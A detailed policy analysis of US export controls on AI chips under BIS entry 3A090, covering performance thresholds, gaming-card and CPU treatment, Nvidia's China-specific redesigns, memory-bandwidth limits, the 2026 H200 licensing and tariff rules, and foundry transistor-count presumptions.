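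The RTX PRO 6000 is the clearest current example of a product whose legal treatment depends on how it is marketed. Its workstation and server editions use the same chip at about the same speed. A seller could ship the workstation edition to China after notifying BIS, if BIS did not object, but would need a full licence for the server edition. Much of the evidence of how each edition is marketed would be Nvidia's own data sheets.

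BIS has not changed the 4,800 threshold, though gaming cards have become faster. The 5090 exceeds it by 40%, and the 5080 would exceed it if it were a third faster.

### CPUs under a rule written for accelerators

Makers of server CPUs cannot use the exemption, because they sell their products for data centres. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) checked more than 900 AI chip products against the rule's criteria of total processing performance (TPP), performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed the product for data centres. The researchers used data sheets and news articles, and prioritised products with a TPP of 1,600 or more. They could not calculate the density of some chips because they could not find the die area.

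They found that a few CPUs already met the thresholds. Tesla's D1 and three versions of the Prodigy, a processor from the start-up Tachyum, appeared to need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to qualify for NAC. The Xeon result matters more, since Tesla built the D1 for its own training computer and Tachyum was still preparing to manufacture the Prodigy in late 2025.

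CPUs cross the thresholds because designers have started to build matrix circuits into their cores. This makes programming easier and saves the time it takes to move data to a separate accelerator. CSET reports that Alibaba's cloud division advertised Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running models, and that Naver, a South Korean company, was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some AI applications. The AI uses of CPUs that CSET's researchers knew of were mainly inference, not training.

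CPU makers rarely publish operations per second, so CSET calculated the figure by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores that each perform 2,048 operations per cycle at 8 bits, and they can all run at 2.9 billion cycles a second:

2,048 × 64 × 2.9 billion = about 380 trillion operations a second

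380 × 8 = about 3,040

With about 1,526 mm² of silicon, the chip's density is 2.0, so it falls under 3A090.b. Intel also lists a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, which it guarantees under heavier load. At that speed, the TPP is about 1,990 and the density is 1.3, so the chip falls outside 3A090 entirely. CSET asked BIS to say which speed counts. CSET used the higher speed, which fits BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum.

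Intel's later Xeon 6980P, released in September 2024, has twice as many cores and runs them all at up to 3.2 billion cycles a second. By CSET's method, its TPP is about 6,700, well within the range covered by 3A090.a, where data-centre chips are not eligible for NAC. Even at its base speed, its TPP is about 4,200. Intel may classify it differently. AMD's EPYC 9965 has 192 cores but no matrix circuits, and its TPP is below 1,600 even at its highest clock speed.

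It is doubtful that BIS meant to control any of these. Its notes to 3A090 list many types of chip but not general-purpose processors, which it did name in a separate entry for slower chips that it revised at the same time. CSET concludes that BIS either did not intend to cover CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for several years. But the list in the notes only gives examples, and 3A090 itself covers any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit that meets the thresholds. CSET reads the text as covering fast CPUs whatever BIS intended, and that reading seems right.

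An exemption would let Chinese companies use the CPUs for inference and move their scarce accelerators to training. CSET expects that if BIS keeps the control, Intel and AMD will make slower versions for China by disabling the matrix circuits or similar features, as Intel once disabled a feature on a desktop processor. CSET also warns that Chinese customers might switch to domestic CPUs out of fear that BIS will cut them off. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. Most customers buy server CPUs to run databases, websites and other ordinary software, so for them the control is a false inclusion, even if the chip could run a language model.

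### Gaming cards in data centres

False exclusions are the greater worry with gaming cards, because some buyers put them in data centres. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that Chinese organisations probably use American gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI work. The paper, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, cites news reports that resellers in China were stockpiling the cards and that workshops were refitting them with more memory or a shape better suited to servers. A large gaming card is often three or four slots thick, with fans that blow air around a desktop case, so few would fit in an ordinary server. The workshops refit the cards after export, when the marketing test has already been applied.

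Nvidia's driver licence forbids the use of many gaming cards in data centres. This helps Nvidia argue that it does not market the cards for that purpose, but the licence is a private contract, and Nvidia cannot enforce it without first finding the data centre. IAPS suggests that GPU makers also withdraw the warranty and technical support from cards used this way. That might deter a commercial cloud company, but probably not a workshop that has replaced the cards' memory chips, since it has presumably given up on the warranty already.

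Gaming cards are attractive for AI training because of their price. IAPS estimates that a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU, which trains large models about three times as fast. On those figures, gaming cards would cost less than a third as much for the same training speed, before counting the extra servers, electricity and engineering. IAPS considers the technical problems manageable with a lot of engineering work. It expects the speed gap to widen to about five times by 2035, partly because GPU makers earn more when businesses have to buy data-centre GPUs.

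IAPS also simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could accumulate by 2035. A well-funded effort might obtain hundreds of thousands or millions, though better policy and enforcement might cut that by about two thirds. The stockpile would probably provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as chips made in China. By this estimate, the exemption weakens the controls, but its importance depends mainly on how well China's own chip industry does.

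Smaller projects don't need a stockpile of chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) told BIS that gaming GPUs are a fairly cheap way to build some specialised models in the areas that worry BIS. A limit on bulk purchases would do little to stop this, because an order for a few dozen cards looks like any other retail order.

IAPS nevertheless recommends keeping the marketing test for now, because it knows of no technical definition that would separate gaming chips from data-centre chips precisely and that GPU designers could not work around. It also recommends that BIS monitor the flow of cards and refuse the licence exceptions to companies on US restricted lists and for any future card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. Refusing exceptions in these cases is a sensible use of NAC, because BIS can judge an individual card without rewriting the thresholds. But it does not cover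 cards below 4,800, which sellers can ship without telling BIS.

### The complaint that the rule catches ordinary products

Companies have complained from the start that the chip rules reach too far. One commenter on the 2022 rule said it affected tens of millions of components, other goods, software and technologies, and that someone would have to label or analyse each one. In January 2025 Nvidia objected that a broader BIS rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs. BIS decided a few months later not to enforce that rule.

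BIS handles gaming cards mostly through Note 2 and NAC. It expected about 3,000 NAC notices a year, taking 950 hours in total, or roughly 20 minutes each. That estimate leaves out the 25-day wait and the chance that BIS will object, which may matter more to a company planning a product launch. Nvidia could have notified BIS about the 4090 and the 5090, but it designed slower cards for China that needed no notice, perhaps because it valued certainty more than the lost speed.

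The complaint is strongest for the fastest gaming cards and for CPUs. It is a weaker argument against covering any gaming chips at all, because the 4090 gaming card and the L40S data-center card share a chip design. A rule that ignored every gaming product would encourage Nvidia's customers to buy the same silicon as a gaming card.

### Exempting chips with built-in limits

In 2023 BIS also asked for solutions in which the hardware itself would prevent large-scale training. The request covered any chip or computer under 3A090 or 4A090, including data-centre accelerators. In BIS's example, a manufacturer would sell a closed set of up to 256 accelerators. They could exchange data freely with each other, but their connection to the outside world would be limited to one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic key held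 in tamper-proof silicon. BIS would then exempt the set from control.

The limit would greatly slow large training runs. If several sets trained a model with 70 billion weights together, they might exchange a two-byte adjustment for every weight after each step. Sending those 140 gigabytes would take 140 seconds, while the step itself may take only a few seconds. A single set of 256 H100s would need more than eight years to train GPT-4, on the assumptions of Sastry and colleagues. The limit would barely slow inference, because one set could hold many copies of a finished model and users exchange only small amounts of text with it. The exemption would therefore suit a government that worries more about who trains the largest models than about who uses them.

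In a 2024 working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, took up BIS's question and examined both the fixed set and an alternative called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how, under offline licensing, a cryptographic key could unlock a chip for a certain number of operations, after which the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained another key. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon become useless. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding offline licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The chips would need certain fairly common security features, and the design would still be vulnerable to physical attack.

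Software limits on gaming cards have failed before, which is a reason for caution about relying on them. Nvidia's driver disables direct communication between 4090s, but *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how the start-up Tiny Corp published a modified driver that restored it. In 2021 Nvidia slowed some gaming cards when they mined cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver without the limit on one model. Miners later found ways around it on others. None of these cases required opening the chip. The think tank CNAS (2024) argued that engineers must strengthen existing security technology before export controls can rely on it. It proposed putting hardware mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with more limited versions on consumer GPUs if BIS came to control those. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that engineers had still barely examined many of the ideas in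 policy proposals.

BIS added no exemption of this kind to the 2025 text of 3A090. Others have suggested giving secure chips easier terms instead of a full exemption. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lowering the annual limit on how much computing power a firm can buy under a separate licence exception, while keeping the higher limit for chips with features that detect smuggling or hinder misuse. A draft chip-security bill in Congress, discussed in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Offline licences could conflict with that bill because they disable a chip whenever its owner fails to renew the key.

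## Interconnect and memory: redesigned chips and revised rules since 2022

BIS has changed what it measures several times since 2022, usually after Nvidia designed a chip for China that fell just outside the existing test. Its first definition covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and exchanged data quickly with other chips. In 2023 BIS dropped the second condition, and since 2024 it has paid more attention to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory.

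### The 2022 definition and the A800

The US government first restricted these chips in August 2022, in a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the forthcoming H100, or any later chip that matched the A100 in both peak arithmetic performance and chip-to-chip speed. Losing its A100 sales in China would have cost Nvidia about $400 million in one quarter, according to EIS's *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022).

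In October BIS turned the test into a public rule. The original 3A090.a covered a chip if it met both of these conditions:

- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length came to 4,800 or more.
- Its transfer rate to and from other chips, added up over all its connections and in both directions, was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

The transfer rate excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor, so a chip's memory bandwidth did not affect whether the rule covered it. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia could not avoid it by selling China an A100 with a software limit that the buyer might remove.

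BIS had a good reason to include interconnect, because the chips in a large training run have to keep exchanging results, which a gaming card rarely needs to do. EIS quotes the think tank CSIS, which thought the White House was trying to limit the controls to chips designed to be networked in data centres and supercomputers. The RTX 4090's arithmetic score was above 4,800, but the 2022 rule did not cover it because it had no fast links to other cards. BIS needed no separate exemption for gaming cards until it dropped the interconnect condition.

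The A100's main links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia's replacement for the Chinese market, the A800, did arithmetic just as fast but had 400 GB/s links, according to a Chinese distributor's specifications reported by Euronews (2022). Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, wording that closely follows the rule's. The chip went into production in the third quarter of 2022, so Nvidia was probably responding to the August letter rather than the October rule. By early November, at least two large Chinese server makers were offering the A800, one in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

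Fortune (2023) describes Nvidia's approach as tweaking its flagship processors and relabeling them. Nvidia did the same with the H100 in March 2023, calling the new version the H800. TechPowerUp listed the H800's link speed as 300 GB/s, against 600 GB/s for the plug-in version of the H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used the server version of the H800, later gave its link speed as 400 GB/s, against 900 GB/s for the H100.

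Slower links between chips could slow a buyer down only a little. A rough calculation can assume that the chips in a training run spend 80% of each step calculating and 20% waiting for data from one another. With the A800's links, the waiting takes 1.5 times as long, so the whole step takes 0.8 + (0.2 × 1.5) = 1.1 times as long. With links of 400 GB/s instead of 900, the step takes 1.25 times as long. Programmers can recover some of the lost time by moving data while the chips calculate. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, though it had to set aside some of each chip's arithmetic units to manage the traffic. It says the training took under two months on 2,048 H800s.

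### Density replaces interconnect

In October 2023 BIS reported that chips outside its first definition could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter and adding performance density to "preempt future workarounds". Once interconnect no longer counted, the A800 and H800 scored the same as the A100 and H100, respectively, so the two chips fell under the new 3A090.a. DigiTimes listed the A800 and H800 among the affected products, along with the L40, L40S and RTX 4090.

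The 2022 rule made the redesign easy because it covered a chip only if the chip met both conditions. A manufacturer could avoid control by failing either one, and would choose whichever mattered less to its customers. Nvidia could slow a chip's links without reducing its computing performance.

In the preamble to the 2023 rule, BIS replied to a commenter who had asked how to calculate the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090, but the new thresholds contain no such parameter. BIS may have been thinking of 3A991.p, a much lower tier of control, which still covers chips with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more.

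BIS also revised the speed score. Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation", and BIS agreed that the text was ambiguous. The old notes required exporters to use the longest bit length of any input or output. The A100 can keep its running total in 32 bits, so a strict reader could have scored it at 312 × 32 = 9,984, twice the figure that BIS's worked example implied. TPP avoids this by using only the bit length of the inputs.

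Buyers had nearly seven months to stock up on H800s before the government told Nvidia on 23 October 2023 to stop exporting them immediately, more than three weeks before the revised rule's general effective date. In the same rule, BIS defended the speed of its 2022 controls by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, uses the H100's design with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives its speed as 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both lead to the same TPP, and the die has the same area as the H100's:

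148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

A chip sold for data centres has to avoid all four branches of 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The H20 does so like this:

| Branch | What the H20 meets | What it misses, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | nothing | TPP of 4,800, by 51% |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 | density of 5.92, by 51% |
| 3A090.b.1 | density of 1.6 | TPP of 2,400, by 1.3% |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 | density of 3.2, by 9% |

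The TPP limit of 2,400 constrained Nvidia more than the density limit of 3.2, which would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600 on an 814 mm² die. The two limits coincide at a die area of 750 mm² (2,400 ÷ 3.2). The TPP limit is stricter for larger dies, and the density limit is stricter for smaller ones.

The H20 is a poor chip for ordinary training because it has only 15% of the H100's peak speed, so a buyer would need 6.7 H20s to match one H100. But Nvidia had no legal reason to weaken anything else. The H20's links run at 900 GB/s, the same as the server version of the H100 and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Its memory is larger than the H100's (96 GB instead of 80) and faster (about 4,000 GB/s instead of 3,350).

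### Why the slower chip can write faster

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a chip serves only a few users, reading the model's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with fewer arithmetic units generates text almost as fast.

Take a model with 30 billion weights, each stored in one byte. For every token the chip reads 30 gigabytes and performs 60 billion operations. Each further user adds arithmetic but no extra reading of the weights. Assume that both chips reach their peak speeds and can read and calculate at the same time, so that whichever job is slower sets the pace:

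| Users served at once | H100, time per token | H20, time per token | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 ms | 7.5 ms | H20, by 19% |
| 40 | 9.0 ms | 8.1 ms | H20, by 10% |
| 200 | 9.0 ms | 40.5 ms | H100, by 4.5 times |

The H20 loses its lead over the H100 at about 44 simultaneous users, when its arithmetic takes as long as the H100 takes to read the model's weights from memory. Model size does not affect this number, because a larger model increases both times by the same proportion.

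For every token it writes, the chip also has to read a store of intermediate results from that conversation. Users cannot share these stores, so long conversations make memory bandwidth more important and help the H20 even when it is busy. Reading a user's prompt favors the H100 because the chip can process all the tokens together, which makes the work mostly arithmetic. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take the H100 about 0.3 seconds and the H20 about 2 seconds. An operator with both kinds of chip could read prompts on the H100s and write answers on the H20s.

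The Institute for Progress says that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from an article that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, before Nvidia had begun delivering the H20, so it must have been a projection. It nearly matches the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds (4,000 ÷ 3,350 = 1.19), and the calculation above suggests that it holds for small groups of users and long conversations. But it is too strong as a general claim about inference, because a company that packs as many users as possible onto each chip would usually do better with H100s. The institute also says that H100s are much better for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

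The claim still matters because developers now do a lot of inference while building a model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Developers also use finished models to produce training data for new ones. When BIS chose its 2023 thresholds to cover chips useful for training, inference made up a smaller part of that work.

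### Controls on the memory itself

BIS began controlling memory in December 2024, but only memory sold separately. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and connected to the processor by a very wide link. BIS said in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that HBM provides the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. A new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM whose "memory bandwidth density", the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type on the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², or nearly 7 GB/s per mm². Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024.

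The control was meant to hold back Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which need HBM for their own accelerators. It worked less well than it might have because, according to the Institute for Progress, the plan leaked nearly six months early and Huawei stockpiled a year's worth of HBM in the meantime.

3A090.c also does not apply to HBM packaged with a processor if processing is the main function of the package. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to import a stack of HBM3 but could buy the same memory attached to an H20. The distinction makes some sense as a way to stop Huawei from building accelerators, since the memory is hard to remove from a finished package without damaging it, but little sense as a way to limit how much inference China can do.

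### The letters of April 2025

In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that this would buy some 1.3 million chips at about $12,000 each, more than all the H20s already in China. It argued that BIS could stop the sale without changing 3A090, because a separate rule restricts exports of much less powerful chips to China if the buyer will use them in a supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion operations a second at 32 bits, or 100 quadrillion at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. By the institute's calculation, about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit into some 15,000 cubic feet, so the buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 sites to stay below the limit.

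The figure of 2,700 depends on a generous reading of "32 bits", because the institute used the H20's speed in TF32, a format that shortens 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. With full 32-bit numbers the H20 performs 44 trillion operations a second instead of 74 trillion, and a supercomputer would need about 4,500 chips. The argument holds because the buyers would still have needed nearly 300 sites. The institute's evidence that Tencent had already built such a machine is weaker. It is partly based on Tencent's published instructions for adapting a finished model, which refer to H20s but do not show how many Tencent used for the original training.

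BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by telling it that its product might go to a forbidden use. The 2022 rule allows BIS to do this orally if written notice follows within two working days. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a notice for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308. The Institute for Progress added a note to its paper saying that the government had found that the exports violated the supercomputer rule. Nvidia's disclosure referred only to a risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer.

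The letters are not public, but Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if its memory bandwidth was 1,400 GB/s or more, if its input and output bandwidth was 1,100 GB/s or more, or if the two together came to 1,700 GB/s or more. With limits like these, BIS had brought back interconnect as a criterion, added memory bandwidth and left out arithmetic speed. The H20's memory bandwidth alone was nearly three times the reported limit.

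The government kept the licence requirement but soon decided to allow sales. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences for the H20, and AMD received similar assurances for the MI308. Both companies agreed in August to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended the decision by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip, which is a fair description of its arithmetic performance but not of its memory bandwidth. The licences led to few sales at first. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October.

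### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so unlike the H20 it far exceeds the 3A090.a thresholds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit covers HBM, which is a form of DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory.

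This was the first time BIS had published a limit on the memory bandwidth of AI processors. To prevent manufacturers from hiding some of that bandwidth, BIS requires applicants to count every connection between the processor and DRAM, wherever the memory is, as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report the interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package and the peak power use, but the rule does not limit these.

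BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two existing products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which it names as examples. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | possible |
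| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | possible |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | possible |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no |

The other conditions make it difficult to design a new chip for these limits. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The total computing power of the units shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales, so its export cap would be zero. An applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

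An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before export and confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. For most other purposes, BIS accepts the manufacturer's own figures. The buyer must keep military users and other forbidden parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China, Russia and six other places. BIS expected only about 100 additional applications a year.

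The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, still face a presumption of refusal, as do sales to Chinese companies' data centres in third countries. Nvidia therefore has to bring H200s into the United States before sending them to China under this policy.

### The tariff definition

Routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect its 25%. On 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, President Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

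The proclamation uses BIS's two measures but sets a minimum and a maximum for each. A chip is subject to the tariff if it falls within either of these bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 fits the first band and the MI325X fits the second. The H100 is eligible for the same export review but is not subject to the tariff under this definition, because its memory is too slow. The B200 is not subject to the tariff either, because it is too fast. An H200 with 5% faster memory would no longer be subject to the tariff but would remain eligible for review. The bands in effect describe two products in technical terms. They were not meant for deciding which chips matter for AI and would be useless for that purpose.

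### The position in late 2026

The remote-access rule of November 2026 apparently did not change the thresholds, so whether 3A090 covers a chip still depends on its TPP, performance density and market. Memory bandwidth matters only if the chip is covered, when BIS decides how to treat a licence application for China under the January policy, assuming BIS has not narrowed that policy since. A new data-centre chip with the H20's computing performance and even faster memory would fall outside 3A090, and BIS would have to rely on a letter to the manufacturer to restrict its export.

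### Chips just below the line

One reading of this history is that a precise threshold gives manufacturers an exact design target. The A800 appeared within weeks of the 2022 rule, and the H20's TPP is 32 points below the limit. Nvidia also designed a chip to fit the unpublished limits in the 2025 letters. Press reports put the memory bandwidth of its RTX Pro 6000D, a data-centre card for China, at 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel had described to its customers. Nvidia's slowed-down gaming cards follow the same pattern.

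These products can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that the controls work, since a chip just below the threshold is still worse than the chips above it. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Matching an H100's peak arithmetic performance with H20s takes nearly four times as much electricity, based on the chips' rated power. If an H100 costs twice as much as an H20, the H20s needed to match it also cost more than three times as much as the H100.

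Both readings are right about some of the chips, depending on what BIS chose to limit. The 2022 rule achieved very little because it let Nvidia keep the A100's full arithmetic performance and reduce only its link speed, by a third, which skilled programmers could largely make up for. The 2023 rule forced Nvidia to cut the H100's arithmetic performance by 85%, which no programmer can make up for in pre-training, but the resulting H20 was still well suited to generating text. The reported limits of 2025 were stricter where the H20 was strong, and the RTX Pro 6000D has only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth. Manufacturers will always build up to the limit, so the better test of a threshold is how much worse the permitted chip is at the work the government wants to prevent.

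By that test, 3A090 still has a gap for inference. The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to close it. BIS could control every data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence if exported separately, or it could add memory bandwidth as a third parameter alongside TPP and density. The institute prefers a control that BIS can update easily, which favours the bandwidth parameter. A bandwidth limit would need an exemption like the one BIS already has for gaming cards. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at about 1,800 GB/s, so the limit in the 2025 letters would cover it on memory bandwidth alone.

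## Classifying chips at the factory, and chips outside American reach

The 3A090 test works well when the company that classifies a chip also knows how fast it is, as Nvidia does with its own designs. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, is a foundry, a contract factory that makes chips other companies have designed. It receives a layout file and the customer's statement of what the chip is. It often ships bare dies for another company to package, so at that stage there is no finished product to score.

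In its January 2025 rule, BIS explained that a foundry may be unable to check the customer's statement because its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. If another company does the packaging, a customer can order a modest die and have it built into a product that exceeds the thresholds. BIS had warned foundries in October 2023 that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence. It later found that chips with fewer transistors, which the warning did not cover, could also meet the 3A090 thresholds.

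### The Sophgo dies

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 to comply with US rules. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. That month, Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

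CSIS, citing government sources, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. A month later, Reuters cited an estimate of almost 3 million by Lennart Heim, then at RAND. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, contains two dies of this type. If none failed in packaging, 2 million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, which together would have as much peak performance as about 760,000 H100s.

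The 910B's die measures about 665 mm², several times the size of a phone processor, and that size might have made TSMC suspicious. But a bare die has no HBM attached, so the order would have lacked one of the two features in the 2023 warning sign.

### The presumption of January 2025

The 2025 rule relies on the manufacturing process, which a foundry always knows. If a logic chip comes from a 16/14-nanometre line or a more advanced one, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The data-centre presumption removes the exemption for gaming and other consumer chips. The same rule applies to packagers, the companies that assemble and test chips for others, but not to anyone further down the supply chain.

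Under the 2025 text, a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in any of three ways:

- An approved or authorized designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, for example on a data sheet, and the figures put it outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
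- An approved packager does the packaging and attests to the same thing.

Approved designers are companies that a committee of US agencies has vetted for their compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. BIS also approved 24 packagers, including TSMC and Samsung. A company cannot join either list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China.

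Authorized designers qualify without this vetting if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly allies, and have no base or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter along with the name and quantity of each 3A090.a product. The vetting form covers warning signs such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

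The transistor limits depend on the year and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year in which the export is completed | Limit for any package | Higher limit for a package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | none |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | none stated |
| 2029 and later | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028 but wrote only "completed in 2027". In a more obvious mistake, BIS wrote in paragraph d of the note that foundries should presume 3A090.a covers a chip if its transistor count is "below" 30 billion, which is the reverse of its explanation in the preamble. BIS reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 to correct a different error but left this one in.

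### Why BIS counts transistors

A foundry cannot easily measure TPP, but it can estimate a transistor count without knowing what the circuits do. It multiplies the die's area by the most transistors per square millimetre that its process allows. Only dies made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process count, so memory stacks usually add nothing to the total. This estimate may be much too high, because real designs are less tightly packed, but a die that is under the limit by this estimate is also under it by its true count. For borderline cases, the foundry can use design software to estimate the transistor count from the layout file.

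With published estimates of TSMC's maximum densities, a die reaches 30 billion at these sizes:

| Process generation | Maximum density (million transistors per mm²) | Die area at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | about 29 | about 1,030 mm² |
| 7 nm | about 91 | about 330 mm² |
| 5 nm | about 138 | about 220 mm² |
| 3 nm | about 216 | about 140 mm² |

No ordinary 16-nanometre die can reach the limit, because lithography machines cannot print one that large. A 665 mm² die at 7 nanometres, like the one in the 910B, has about 60 billion transistors by this estimate. Sophgo also could not have been an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence under this rule unless the exact count from the layout file had been less than half the estimate.

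More transistors generally allow more arithmetic, but the ratio varies a lot. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,992, or about 92 per billion transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 198 per billion. A chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,800 at the A100's ratio and about 5,900 at the H100's, well above the 4,800 threshold. Under the cruder method of counting, a chip laid out like the H100 would reach an estimated 30 billion transistors at about 220 mm², where its TPP would be about 4,200, but its performance density would still put it in 3A090.a.

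BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is too confident if the designer is as good as Nvidia, though few unapproved designers are that good. Being below the limit doesn't change a chip's legal classification, but the foundry may have no reason to suspect that the chip needs a licence.

The test also catches large chips that do little AI arithmetic, such as network switches, programmable chips and server processors without matrix circuits. Most big American suppliers of these chips are approved designers and can provide a data sheet. A start-up in a country outside the allied groups would need BIS's approval or a licence, even if its chip could barely run a neural network.

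### The changes of 2026

BIS planned to tighten the terms for authorized designers on 13 April 2026. A few days before, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the change to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

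After the deadline, a designer will be authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Read literally, the text penalizes companies that applied early. One that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting will lose its status at the end of the year, while one that applies in December will keep it until June.

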